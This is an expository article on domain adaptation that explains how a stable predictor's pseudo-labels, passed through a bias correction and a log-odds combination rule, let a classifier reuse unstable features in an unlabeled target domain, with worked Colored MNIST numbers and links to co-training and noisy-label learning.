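# Reusing unstable features at test time with the help of a stable predictor

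## Stable features, unstable features and the accuracy that invariance gives up

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a patient's record, and returns a label from a short list, usually with a probability. Developers fit it to examples whose labels they know. Its accuracy tends to drop on cases from a different setting, such as another hospital, camera or year. Researchers call each setting a domain (or an "environment"). Developers have labels for the training domains but not for the target domain, where someone wants to use the classifier.

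Part of the drop in accuracy comes from features whose relation to the label changes between domains. One remedy restricts the classifier to features for which that relation stays the same. This is safe, but it discards information that would have helped in individual domains. More recent methods keep the restricted classifier and use it, together with unlabeled data from the target domain, to work out how the discarded features relate to the label there.

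*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature $X_S$ as stable if $P(Y \mid X_S)$, the probability of the label $Y$ given the feature, is the same in every domain. A feature $X_U$ is unstable if $P(Y \mid X_U)$ changes between domains. Much of the literature calls unstable features "spurious", which is a slightly unfortunate word because it suggests that they carry no real information. They may carry a great deal of information about the label, but their relationship to it changes between domains. A stable predictor is a classifier that uses only stable features.

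Stable features are often causal, but they do not have to be. The usual argument for relying on causes is that the mechanism producing the label stays the same while everything around it varies, but a symptom can be stable too. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) uses skin cancer as a toy example. The causes of the disease form one invariant set of features, and the causes plus one symptom form a larger and more informative invariant set, provided the symptom appears in the same way in both patient groups.

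### Colored MNIST

The standard illustration is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019 together with the method described below. The task is to classify images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as 0–4 or 5–9. They flip a random quarter of the labels, so even a perfect reading of the digit's shape gives the correct label only 75% of the time in every domain. They then color each digit red or green. Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. Shape is therefore the stable feature, and color is the unstable one even though it predicts the label better in both training domains.

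Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the training examples and picks the parameters with the lowest average loss. With two training domains of equal size, color agrees with the label in 85% of the pool and shape in 75%. If their errors are independent given the label, color is right in about 65% of the images where the two point to different labels. The classifier with the lowest average loss therefore follows color whenever they disagree, and it is right 10% of the time in the test domain. Trained networks follow color slightly less strictly, but *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) still reports only 27.2% accuracy for ERM, well below chance.

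Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the 2019 method, adds a constraint. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one and the same classifier $w$ on top of it is optimal in each training domain separately:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R^e(\tilde w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$. Color fails this test. The best probability to attach to a color is 0.9 in one domain and 0.8 in the other, and no single number is right for both. Shape passes, since 0.75 is correct in each. The constrained problem is too hard to solve directly, so practitioners use a version called IRMv1, which Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, describe compactly: multiply the model's output by a dummy factor fixed at 1, and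 penalize the squared slope of each domain's loss with respect to that factor. A classifier that reads color at a compromise confidence of 0.85 is underconfident in the first domain and overconfident in the second. Both slopes are nonzero and the penalty bites.

In practice, IRM does not reliably produce a stable predictor. On synthetic data with the same structure, where the stable feature is right 75% of the time, Eastwood and colleagues measured 74.9% accuracy for IRM, which is about as good as a stable predictor can be. But *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a worst-case error on Colored MNIST of roughly 0.65 for IRM, which is lower than ERM's 0.95 but still worse than guessing. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, IRM performed worse than ERM. The paper's explanation is that IRM imposes the wrong kind of invariance when the label produces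 the features, as it does for color. That explanation may be incomplete, because Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM could handle such data as long as the class proportions stayed the same across domains. The theory of reuse requires a stable predictor, so it does not automatically apply to a predictor trained with IRM.

### The running example in numbers

Suppose the stable predictor, which uses shape, is in fact stable. It outputs a probability of 0.75 for an image whose shape suggests "5–9". A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability $p$, a fraction $p$ has the label, so three quarters of those images should carry the label "5–9". The predictor can also provide a pseudo-label, a label that comes from a model's prediction instead of from observation, for every image in the target domain. A quarter of these pseudo-labels are wrong, but this error rate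 is known in advance, unlike the error rate of predictions from color.

A simplified version of the digit example allows exact arithmetic. The label is binary and balanced, and the two binary features, shape and color, are independent given the label (Eastwood and colleagues call this complementarity). Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Color does so 90% of the time once its relationship to the label in the target domain is known, which in Colored MNIST is the reverse of the relationship in training. Bayes' rule then gives the following.

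| Shape and color | Share of cases | Probability that shape is right | Probability that color is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| point to the same label | 70% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| point to different labels | 30% | 25% | 75% |

The best classifier goes along with both when they agree and sides with color when they do not. Its accuracy is 0.70 × 0.964 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.90, exactly the accuracy of color alone. This is no accident of the numbers. If shape is right with probability $s$ and color with probability $c$, both at least one half, the best joint accuracy is

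$$sc + \max\{s(1-c),\ c(1-s)\} = \max\{s, c\}.$$

So in this example, using both features together is never more accurate than using the better one alone. Reusing color raises accuracy only if color predicts the label better than shape does, which requires color to agree with the label in more than 75% or fewer than 25% of target cases (below 25%, the prediction from color is reversed). Between those values, even a perfect adaptation procedure does not improve accuracy.

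Color can still improve the probabilities when it doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose color is right only 60% of the time. Adding it leaves accuracy at 75%, but the probability that shape is right, previously 0.75 in every case, becomes 0.82 for the 55% of cases where shape and color agree and 0.67 for the rest. A doctor who treats only when the probability of disease exceeds 80% would treat nobody using the stable predictor alone. With the second feature added, the doctor would treat the 27.5% of patients for whom both features point to the disease. The average log loss, a score that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, falls only slightly, from 0.562 to 0.547. If color is right 90% of the time, using both features gives a log loss of 0.277, against 0.325 for color alone, so shape still improves the probabilities even though it no longer affects the decisions.

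The max rule depends on shape being equally reliable for every image. Real stable predictors are more confident in some cases than in others, so the running example is pessimistic about how much combining shape and color can help. Suppose shape were right 95% of the time on the half of the images where it is clear, and 55% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy would still be 75%, but the best joint classifier could use shape on the first half and color on the second, for an accuracy of 92.5%.

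### What invariance costs on real data

Invariance seems to give up a lot on Colored MNIST, where ignoring color, an easily visible feature, loses 15 points of accuracy. But the dataset is artificial, and the correlation between color and label reverses by design.

Grunenwald and colleagues ran a test slightly closer to practice, using real text with an artificial cue added. They trained one linear layer on top of a frozen language encoder, on book reviews, news articles and film plots, and tied the cue to the label in three ways. On data resembling the training domains, IRM scored between 2.2 and 11.7 points below ERM in all nine combinations of text and cue. This loss was modest compared with its gain over ERM of 6.9 to 58.1 points when the cue reversed.

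The same results also show how much accuracy the invariant classifier gives up after the reversal, when the cue still predicts the label but in the opposite direction. On the book reviews, with a cue that depended directly on the label, ERM fell to 11.7% and IRM scored 67.2%. Because the task is binary, someone who knew about the reversal could have swapped the ERM classifier's two answers and scored 88.3%, about 21 points more than IRM. On film plots, the swapped ERM classifier would have scored 85.3%, compared with 72.8% for IRM.

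The trade-off is harder to accept when the unstable cue has meaning of its own. A further experiment added actors' names to film reviews, using Morgan Freeman to mark positive reviews and Adam Sandler to mark negative ones. A strong IRM penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on untouched reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. The penalty apparently suppressed some legitimate sentiment along with the names.

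Invariance looks less useful on data where no one has deliberately planted an unstable feature. Nastl and Hardt's 2024 paper, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 prediction tasks on tables of personal data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had natural domains, such as regions or population groups. They sorted the features by hand into a "causal" set, whose features almost certainly influence the outcome and are not plausibly influenced by it, and a wider "arguably causal" set that includes the doubtful cases. They then tuned many learning methods on each set. On all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy, within error bars, both inside and outside the training domains. On seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the majority label. IRM and related methods,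 where they could be run, never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal set.

This is partly a comparison of few features with many, since the causal set has only 5 of 7,491 features for hospital mortality and 4 of 25 for diabetes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same grouping and reports averages that help to separate the effects. Tested outside its training domains, the tree-based method XGBoost scored 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. The strict selection therefore lowered the score by about seven points, and the generous one by only 0.3. With a plain neural network, the generous selection scored slightly higher than the full set, 73.8% to 73.3%. These are averages over a handful of random, untuned settings, so differences of half a point are weak evidence, though the seven-point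 drop looks more reliable.

Discarding "unsafe" features can hurt accuracy under domain shift, the situation it is meant to protect against, and this may be because the features that are kept are not the stable ones. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the label changes between domains, for three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the features tagged as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, changed the most, while many without the tag barely changed, so the causal set was not the stable set. The reply also includes a synthetic regression with one causal feature and several others. The model with all features did better when the other features kept their training relation to the outcome, and the causal model did better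 when that relation changed sign.

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounding, meaning an unobserved factor that influences both the features and the label and whose distribution differs between domains. A state's economic policy, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. The observed causes may then have no stable relation to the label, and seemingly irrelevant features help because they contain information about the hidden factor. This is more worrying for reuse than a sorting error, which can in principle be corrected, because under hidden confounding there may be no stable predictor to rely on.

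Nastl and Hardt stress that their results do not contradict the theory, only the realism of its assumptions. Invariance improves accuracy only when the shift is large, and the tabular benchmarks may not contain many large shifts. In Colored MNIST, for example, the agreement between color and label could fall from 85% to 76% and the color-following classifier would still beat the shape-only one.

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariant predictors so often lose to ERM on realistic benchmarks. The training domains are usually insufficient to identify the invariant features, and even the right invariant features may predict weakly in a specific target domain. Reusing unstable features addresses only weak prediction and assumes that the invariant features have already been identified well enough. It can therefore help most when a trustworthy stable predictor exists and a strongly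 predictive feature's relationship to the label changes drastically across domains. Colored MNIST combines these conditions by construction, but the tabular studies give little reason to expect this combination by default.

### What the target domain has to offer

How much of the lost accuracy is within reach depends on what is known about the target.

Without target data, the developer must choose one prediction rule before deployment. In the running example, the stable predictor guarantees 75% accuracy. A classifier that uses color as it did in training may score 90% or 10%, and the developer cannot know which in advance.

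A few target labels change this. If color predicts the label correctly either 90% or 10% of the time in the target, a single labeled image identifies the correct case with probability 0.9, and a majority vote over five labeled images is wrong less than 1% of the time. Jiang and Veitch's 2022 method, ACTIR, applies this principle. It separates stable from unstable features in the training domains, then adapts its use of the unstable ones with a small labeled sample from the target. One binary feature with two possible readings is the easiest case. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues show that the number of labels needed to pick the best of several candidate predictors grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and shrinks as the gap in target error between them widens. They also prove a matching limit: when the gap is too small for the number of labels, no algorithm can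 reliably exploit the better candidate.

A common case falls between these, where unlabeled data is plentiful, as when the new hospital has thousands of scans but no diagnoses yet. The question is when unlabeled data can recover the accuracy that a few labels would have given.

The colors of the target images alone cannot show which label each color indicates, because when the labels are balanced, half the images are red and half are green either way. A wrong guess also loses more accuracy than a right one gains. Using color correctly raises accuracy from 75% to 90%, while reversing the relationship lowers it to 10%. An adaptation procedure that chooses between the two must therefore be right just over 81% of the time to match, on average, the accuracy of ignoring color.

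The unlabeled images show how shape and color occur together, and the relation between shape and label is already known. Pseudo-labels based on shape are wrong a quarter of the time, but Eastwood and colleagues proved that a color classifier fitted to them need not inherit the mistakes. If shape is stable and informative, and its errors are independent of color's errors given the label, a correction formula recovers the true relation between color and label. With enough unlabeled data, this works even when the stable predictor is barely better than chance.

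## How stable predictions reveal what an unstable feature means

The developer can learn $P(Y \mid X_S)$ from training data, and it stays the same in the target domain because $X_S$ is stable. Unlabeled target data give $P(X_S, X_U)$, the frequency of each combination of features there. But the best classifier for the target domain needs $P(Y \mid X_S, X_U)$. Recovering it is a marginal problem, which means reconstructing a joint distribution from distributions over some of its variables.

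In general, the first two quantities do not determine the third. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives a counterexample. Let $X_S$ and $X_U$ be two independent fair coins that show 0 or 1. In one world, the label is 1 only when both coins show 1. In another, it is 1 only when $X_S$ shows 1 and $X_U$ shows 0. The coins have the same distribution in both worlds, so more unlabeled data would not help distinguish the worlds. The relation between $X_S$ and the label is also the same: the label is never 1 when $X_S$ is 0, and it is 1 half the time when $X_S$ is 1. But when $X_U$ is 0, the label is never 1 in the first world and is 1 half the time in the second.

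Three binary variables have eight joint probabilities, which sum to 1, so seven are free. The target data fix three of them and the stable relation fixes two more. Independence of the features given the label supplies two equations for the remaining two, one for each value of the label.

Theorem 4.4 in Eastwood and colleagues' paper, applied to a target domain, requires that $X_S$ is stable, that $X_S$ and $X_U$ are complementary (independent given the label within the domain), and that $X_S$ is informative (not independent of $Y$ within the domain).

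The coin example violates complementarity, but informativeness is also necessary. If $X_S$ is a coin flip unrelated to everything else, the label could equal $X_U$ or be another unrelated coin flip, and the observable data would look the same in both cases.

The theorem does not require $X_U$ to be unstable, so it also covers a feature that nobody measured in the training domains. For example, a developer with a diabetes predictor based on age and genetics could use that predictor to learn how glucose levels relate to diabetes in new, undiagnosed patients.

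Eastwood and colleagues also work out which causal structures fit the premises, assuming that there are no hidden common causes and that no other variable influences the domain. An unstable feature that adds information beyond $X_S$ must then be an effect of the label, as color is in Colored MNIST. The stable features can be causes of the label, effects of the label that the domain does not influence, or other causes of those effects.

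### Why the joint predictor learns nothing from its own pseudo-labels

Let $f_S$ be the stable predictor's probability that the label is 1. The theorem uses pseudo-labels $\hat Y$ drawn at random with this probability. If a digit's shape gives "5–9" a probability of 0.75, its pseudo-label is "5–9" with probability 0.75 and "0–4" otherwise. Given $X_S$, the pseudo-label then has the same distribution as the true label. The derivation needs this property, even though always choosing the more likely label would produce fewer mistakes.

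Training a predictor on shape and color together, with the pseudo-labels treated as true, fails to make use of color, because color doesn't help predict the pseudo-label of an image whose shape is already known. An image with $f_S = 0.75$ gets the pseudo-label "5–9" three times in four whether it is red or green. If the joint predictor starts from the log-odds of $f_S$ and adds a term that depends on color, the term that minimizes the log loss on the pseudo-labels is zero, so training returns the stable predictor unchanged. If the pseudo-labels always take the likelier label, the stable predictor already reproduces them with 100% accuracy, so adding color can't improve the accuracy.

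The remedy is to fit a classifier on $X_U$ alone. Color predicts the pseudo-label when shape is hidden, because color is related to the true label, the true label is related to shape, and shape determines the odds of the pseudo-label. Fitting the two features separately can lose information. For example, if the label were 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, neither coin alone would help predict the label, even though the two together would determine it. Complementarity rules this case out.

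The color classifier still predicts the pseudo-label, but the developer wants the true label. The classifier's output also has to be combined with the stable prediction.

### Pseudo-label accuracy without labels

Let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the accuracies of the pseudo-labels on the two classes:

$$e_0 = P(\hat Y = 0 \mid Y = 0), \qquad e_1 = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1).$$

(The paper writes them as $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$, which is a little confusing because that letter usually stands for an error.) Measuring an accuracy normally takes true labels. Here the stable predictor is enough. For a case with stable probability $f_S$, the true label and the pseudo-label are two independent draws with the same probability, so both equal 1 with probability $f_S^2$. Averaging over the target domain gives $P(\hat Y = 1, Y = 1) = \mathbb{E}[f_S^2]$, and the share of cases with label 1 is $\mathbb{E}[f_S]$.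 Therefore

$$e_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_S^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f_S]}, \qquad e_0 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-f_S)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[1-f_S]}.$$

Both averages use only the stable predictor's outputs on unlabeled target cases. In the running example, $f_S$ is 0.75 for half of the images and 0.25 for the other half, so $e_1 = 0.3125/0.5 = 0.625$, and $e_0$ is the same by symmetry. The random pseudo-labels are therefore wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for pseudo-labels that follow the more likely label.

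The quantity $e_0 + e_1 - 1$ will soon appear as a denominator, so it must not be zero. Eastwood and colleagues prove as a lemma that it is positive exactly when $X_S$ is informative. A little algebra on the two formulas shows the same thing. With $p = P(Y=1)$,

$$e_0 + e_1 - 1 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_S)}{p(1-p)}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of the label's variance that the stable predictor explains. It is zero only if $f_S$ gives every case the same probability, in which case $X_S$ carries no information about the label.

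The formula also shows an advantage of drawing pseudo-labels at random over choosing the likelier label. In a clinic where 70% of patients have a disease, a stable predictor might give half the patients a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.8. The likelier label is then "diseased" for everyone, so labels chosen that way contain no information. Random draws barely preserve the difference between the two groups, with $e_1 = 0.714$, $e_0 = 0.333$, and a denominator of 0.048.

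### The bias correction

Let $q$ be the unknown $P(Y=1 \mid X_U)$ for some value of the unstable feature. Among cases with that value, a fraction $q$ has label 1 and receives a correct pseudo-label with probability $e_1$. The remaining $1-q$ has label 0 and receives a wrong one with probability $1-e_0$. Adding the two routes to a pseudo-label of 1 gives

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U) = e_1 q + (1-e_0)(1-q) = (e_0+e_1-1)\,q + 1 - e_0.$$

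Complementarity justifies using the same $e_0$ and $e_1$ for every value of $X_U$. The pseudo-label depends only on $X_S$, and given the true label $X_S$ is independent of $X_U$, so the pseudo-labels are equally accurate on red and green images of the same class. (If shape misled more often on green images, the two accuracies would depend on color and this step would fail.) Solving for $q$ gives the bias correction:

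$$P(Y=1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U) + e_0 - 1}{e_0 + e_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose that in the target domain 90% of the green images carry the label "5–9" and 90% of the red ones carry "0–4", which the developer doesn't know. In an idealized sample of 1,600 target images, with no sampling error, the developer would see this:

| Color | Shape suggests "5–9" ($f_S$ = 0.75) | Shape suggests "0–4" ($f_S$ = 0.25) | Average $f_S$ |
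|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 560 | 240 | 0.60 |
| Red | 240 | 560 | 0.40 |

The average of $f_S$ over the green images is the rate at which they receive the pseudo-label "5–9". The correction turns this rate into $(0.60 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.90$. For red images, it gives $(0.40 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.10$. If the colors had the opposite meaning, the two rows would swap and the correction would return 0.10 for green. Unlabeled data can therefore reveal the direction of the relationship, which the colors alone cannot.

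A color that never occurred with "5–9" would have a pseudo-label rate of 0.375, and a color that always did would have a rate of 0.625. The correction rescales this interval to run from 0 to 1.

When accuracy is the same on both classes, the correction does not change which label a color indicates, since 0.60 and 0.90 are both above one half. The correction can change the indicated label when the accuracies differ, as in the clinic example. There the pseudo-label rate must lie between 0.667 and 0.714 whatever the value of the second feature, so a classifier fitted to the pseudo-labels without the correction would call every patient diseased, even patients whose second feature ruled the disease out.

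### Combining the two predictions

The theorem's last step produces a prediction from both features. It is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of label 1 divided by the probability of label 0. By Bayes' rule and complementarity,

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid X_S, X_U)}{P(Y=0 \mid X_S, X_U)} = \frac{P(X_S \mid Y=1)\,P(X_U \mid Y=1)\,P(Y=1)}{P(X_S \mid Y=0)\,P(X_U \mid Y=0)\,P(Y=0)}.$$

Applying Bayes' rule again to each feature separately, the ratio $P(X_S \mid Y=1)/P(X_S \mid Y=0)$ equals the odds given $X_S$ divided by the base odds, $P(Y=1)/P(Y=0)$. The same goes for $X_U$. The joint odds are therefore the odds given $X_S$, times the odds given $X_U$, divided by the base odds. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum. With $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds,

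$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid X_S, X_U) = \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid X_S) + \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid X_U) - \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1).$$

The subtraction is needed because both predictions already include the base rate. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and each of two independent signs alone raises the probability to 50%. The odds are 1 given either sign, and the base odds are 1/9, so the joint odds are 9 and the probability is 90%. Without the subtraction, the probability would stay at 50%. ACTIR, the method that uses target labels, adds the two log-odds without subtracting the base rate. This is harmless because ACTIR fits the joint prediction to true labels, which lets the unstable term absorb the constant.

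In the digit example, the base odds are 1 to 1. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1 and color gives 9 to 1. When they agree, the joint odds are 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 3 in favor of color, a probability of 0.75. Bayes' rule gave the same values earlier when the color–label relation was known, but here the developer obtained them without any target labels.

When color and shape disagree, the bias correction determines which one decides the label. Without it, color would enter the rule with a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Shape's odds of 3 to 1 would outweigh color's in every disagreement, and accuracy would stay at 75%. With the correction, color outweighs shape and accuracy rises to 90%. The uncorrected color classifier already favors the right labels, but its probability is too low to outweigh shape's.

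### How a weak predictor can train a better one

Researchers often call the model that supplies pseudo-labels the teacher and the model trained on them the student. In the digit example, the teacher is right 75% of the time and the student 90%. It seems odd that the student could outperform the teacher, which supplied all its training labels.

The correction works because, among images with the same true label, color gives no clue to which shapes are misleading. A misleading shape gives an image the wrong pseudo-label, and these errors are equally common among green and red images with the same true label. The color classifier learns one pseudo-label rate for all green images and one for all red ones, so the errors bring the two rates closer together by a known factor, which the correction reverses.

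For a balanced binary stable feature with accuracy $a$, $f_S$ is either $a$ or $1-a$. Both class accuracies are then $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, and the denominator is

$$e_0 + e_1 - 1 = 2\left[a^2 + (1-a)^2\right] - 1 = (2a-1)^2.$$

It is positive for any $a$ other than one half. The table keeps green at 90% "5–9" and varies the accuracy of shape.

| Accuracy of shape, $a$ | Denominator, $(2a-1)^2$ | Pseudo-label rate for green | Corrected value | Shift in the corrected value if the rate is off by 0.01 |
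|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.824 | 0.90 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.516 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.504 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The corrected value is the same in every row, so with unlimited data a teacher that is right 55% of the time is as good as one that is right 95% of the time. The last column shows the drawback of a weak teacher. At 55%, the whole signal is the difference between 0.504 and 0.496, so an error of one percentage point in the estimated rate is enough to move the answer from one end of the scale to the other. A weak teacher therefore needs far more unlabeled data. It also makes the method much more sensitive to small violations of the assumptions, which more data would not fix.

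### The adaptation procedure

Algorithm 1 of the paper turns the theorem into a procedure. Its inputs are a calibrated stable predictor and $n$ unlabeled target cases, each with its stable and unstable features.

1. Compute $\hat Y_i = f_S(X_{S,i})$ for every case. These are "soft" pseudo-labels: the algorithm keeps the probability itself where the theorem draws a random label.
2. Add them up to get $n_1$, the expected number of cases with label 1.
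3. Estimate the two accuracies, $\hat e_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_i \hat Y_i f_S(X_{S,i})$ and $\hat e_0 = \frac{1}{n-n_1}\sum_i (1-\hat Y_i)(1-f_S(X_{S,i}))$.
4. Fit a classifier $\tilde f_U$ that predicts the soft pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
5. Apply the bias correction to the output of $\tilde f_U$, and replace any result below 0 by 0 and any result above 1 by 1.
6. For each case, add the log-odds of the stable and the corrected unstable prediction, subtract the log-odds of $n_1/n$, and convert the result back to a probability.

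On the 1,600 images, step 2 gives $n_1 = 800$, step 3 gives 0.625 twice, step 4 gives 0.60 for green and 0.40 for red, and step 5 gives 0.90 and 0.10. Soft pseudo-labels avoid the extra noise from random draws. They do not change the limits in the derivation, because the average of $f_S$ over the green images equals the expected share of "5–9" draws among them.

Only step 4 involves any training, so the stable predictor and the feature extractors stay unchanged. Step 4 can use any type of classifier that estimates probabilities well. The clipping in step 5 can cause errors. A corrected probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so the stable feature has no effect in step 6 unless it also gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The true probability may be far from 0 or 1, since an unlucky sample can push the corrected value outside that range before it is clipped.

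### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, two accuracies are no longer enough, because a mistake can go to any of several wrong classes. A confusion matrix $C$ takes their place. Its entry $C_{y,y'} = P(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y')$ is the probability that a case of class $y'$ gets the pseudo-label $y$. The unlabeled data give an estimate by the same argument as before:

$$\hat C_{y,y'} = \frac{\sum_i f_{S,y}(X_{S,i})\, f_{S,y'}(X_{S,i})}{\sum_i f_{S,y'}(X_{S,i})},$$

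where $f_{S,y}$ is the stable predictor's probability for class $y$. Let $\tilde q$ be the list of pseudo-label probabilities given $X_U$ and $q$ the list of true-label probabilities. Complementarity implies $\tilde q = Cq$, so the bias correction consists of solving this system of equations for $q$.

If $C$ is invertible, $q = C^{-1}\tilde q$. But inverting an estimated matrix can be numerically unstable and can yield negative probabilities. Algorithm 2, the multiclass version, therefore finds the $q$ with nonnegative entries summing to 1 that minimizes the squared distance between $\hat C q$ and $\tilde q$. For each class, it then multiplies the stable probability by the corrected unstable probability and divides by the base rate of the class. Finally, it rescales the results to sum to 1.

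For two classes, the confusion matrix $C$ is invertible exactly when the stable predictor is informative, since the determinant of $C$ is $e_0 + e_1 - 1$. For three classes, the predictor can be informative without $C$ being invertible. Suppose it recognizes cats perfectly but always gives dogs and foxes equal probability. It is very informative, but the columns of $C$ for dogs and foxes are identical, so no unlabeled sample can show which of the two an unstable feature indicates. More generally, the rank of $C$ cannot exceed the number of different probability lists that the stable predictor produces. A stable feature with only two values is therefore never enough to identify an unstable feature's relation to three classes, however strongly the stable feature predicts the label.

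### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.6 concerns what happens to Algorithm 1 as the number of unlabeled target cases grows without limit. Suppose the three premises hold and the classifier from step 4 converges to the true pseudo-label probability $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U)$. Then the output of the algorithm converges to $P(Y=1 \mid X_S, X_U)$ for almost every combination of features, and its error rate converges to the lowest that any classifier using those two features could achieve. (The formal statement in the appendix puts the true-label probability in the condition on step 4. The proof uses the pseudo-label probability, as does the informal statement in the main text.)

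The proof follows the steps of the algorithm. By the law of large numbers, the estimated accuracies and the estimated base rate converge to their true values. The correction and the combination rule are continuous as long as the denominator stays away from zero, so small errors in their inputs cause small errors in the output. The remaining case is when one feature makes label 1 certain and the other makes label 0 certain, so their log-odds are infinite in opposite directions. This case has probability zero.

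Unusually, the result sets no limit on how far the target domain may be from the training domains. Many earlier error bounds for learning across domains include a distance term that doesn't shrink with more data. Here the relation between $X_U$ and the label can change in any way, because the algorithm learns it afresh in the target domain.

However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a developer can't use it to determine whether 500 images are enough. It also assumes that the exact $P(Y \mid X_S)$ is known, while a real developer has only an estimate from finite training data. Finally, the guarantee covers only one pass of the algorithm. It no longer holds if the developer runs the algorithm again with the improved joint predictions as pseudo-labels, because those predictions depend on color as well as shape and so are no longer independent of color given the label.

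### Co-training and noisy labels

Two older lines of research contain most of the ideas behind this approach. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied examples that come with two descriptions, or views. They tested co-training on finding course home pages among 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments. One view was the text of a page, and the other was the text of links pointing to it. They trained one classifier on each view with 12 labeled pages, then let each classifier label the unlabeled pages it was most confident about and add them to the shared training set. After 30 rounds, the combined classifier had an error of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labeled pages alone. These figures are averages over five random splits of one small dataset, and nearly all of the improvement in the separate classifiers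 was in the one trained on page text.

Their theorem is closer to the subject than their algorithm. If the views are independent given the label, a weak predictor on the first view is enough to learn an accurate classifier on the second from unlabeled data only, provided the second problem is learnable from randomly corrupted labels. The proof treats the weak predictor's output as a noisy label for the second view. Let $p$ be the share of positive cases, $c$ the share that the weak predictor flags, and $q$ the share of flagged cases that are positive. The error rates on the two classes, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then satisfy

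$$1 - \alpha - \beta = \frac{c\,(q-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

This is the denominator of the bias correction in different notation, and it is positive whenever a flag makes the label more likely. Blum and Mitchell also find their theorem suspiciously strong, and remark that it can be read as showing why conditional independence is not so plausible for web pages after all.

Unlike domain adaptation, their setting assumes that each view determines the label perfectly, which rules out the running example. It also assumes that the labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same distribution, so nothing has to be stable. Their combined classifier multiplies the two probabilities without dividing by the base rate. If 22% of pages are course pages and each classifier gives a page a 50% probability of being one, the combined probability should be 78% when the views are independent given the label, but the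 product rule gives 50%.

The other line of research concerns labels that are wrong at random, with an error rate that depends only on the true class. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to train on such data when the two error rates, $\rho_{+1}$ for positive cases and $\rho_{-1}$ for negative ones, are known and sum to less than 1. They derived the same straight-line relation between the noisy-label and true-label probabilities, with $e_1 = 1-\rho_{+1}$ and $e_0 = 1-\rho_{-1}$. One of their methods corrects the loss function before training, whereas Algorithm 1 corrects the probabilities afterwards. For a prediction $t$ and an observed label $y$, the method replaces the loss $\ell$ by

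$$\tilde\ell(t, y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1 - \rho_{+1} - \rho_{-1}},$$

which on average equals the loss on the true label. With the error rates of the running example, 0.375 for each class, every case counts 2.5 times toward its observed label and −1.5 times toward the other. On a synthetic dataset the methods in the paper reached more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. Later work by the same group, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, extended the approach to a family of performance measures.

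The contribution of Eastwood and colleagues is mostly in how they combine these ideas. The stable feature lets them use labels from one distribution in another, which neither older approach attempts. Their combination rule then gives a predictor that uses both features, whereas work on noisy labels stops at the classifier trained on those labels. The most useful step is probably calculating the error rates. Natarajan and colleagues assumed in their theory that the rates are known and tuned them by cross-validation in their experiments. When pseudo-labels are drawn from a known probability, their error rates can be calculated from that probability. However, with this calculation, a mistake in the stable predictor's probabilities also causes a mistake in the correction, and the target domain has no labels that would expose it.

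## When the two kinds of feature share their errors

The argument depends mostly on complementarity, which requires that, among images with the same label, errors in predictions from shape are unrelated to errors in predictions from color. We can't check this in the target domain because it has no labels.

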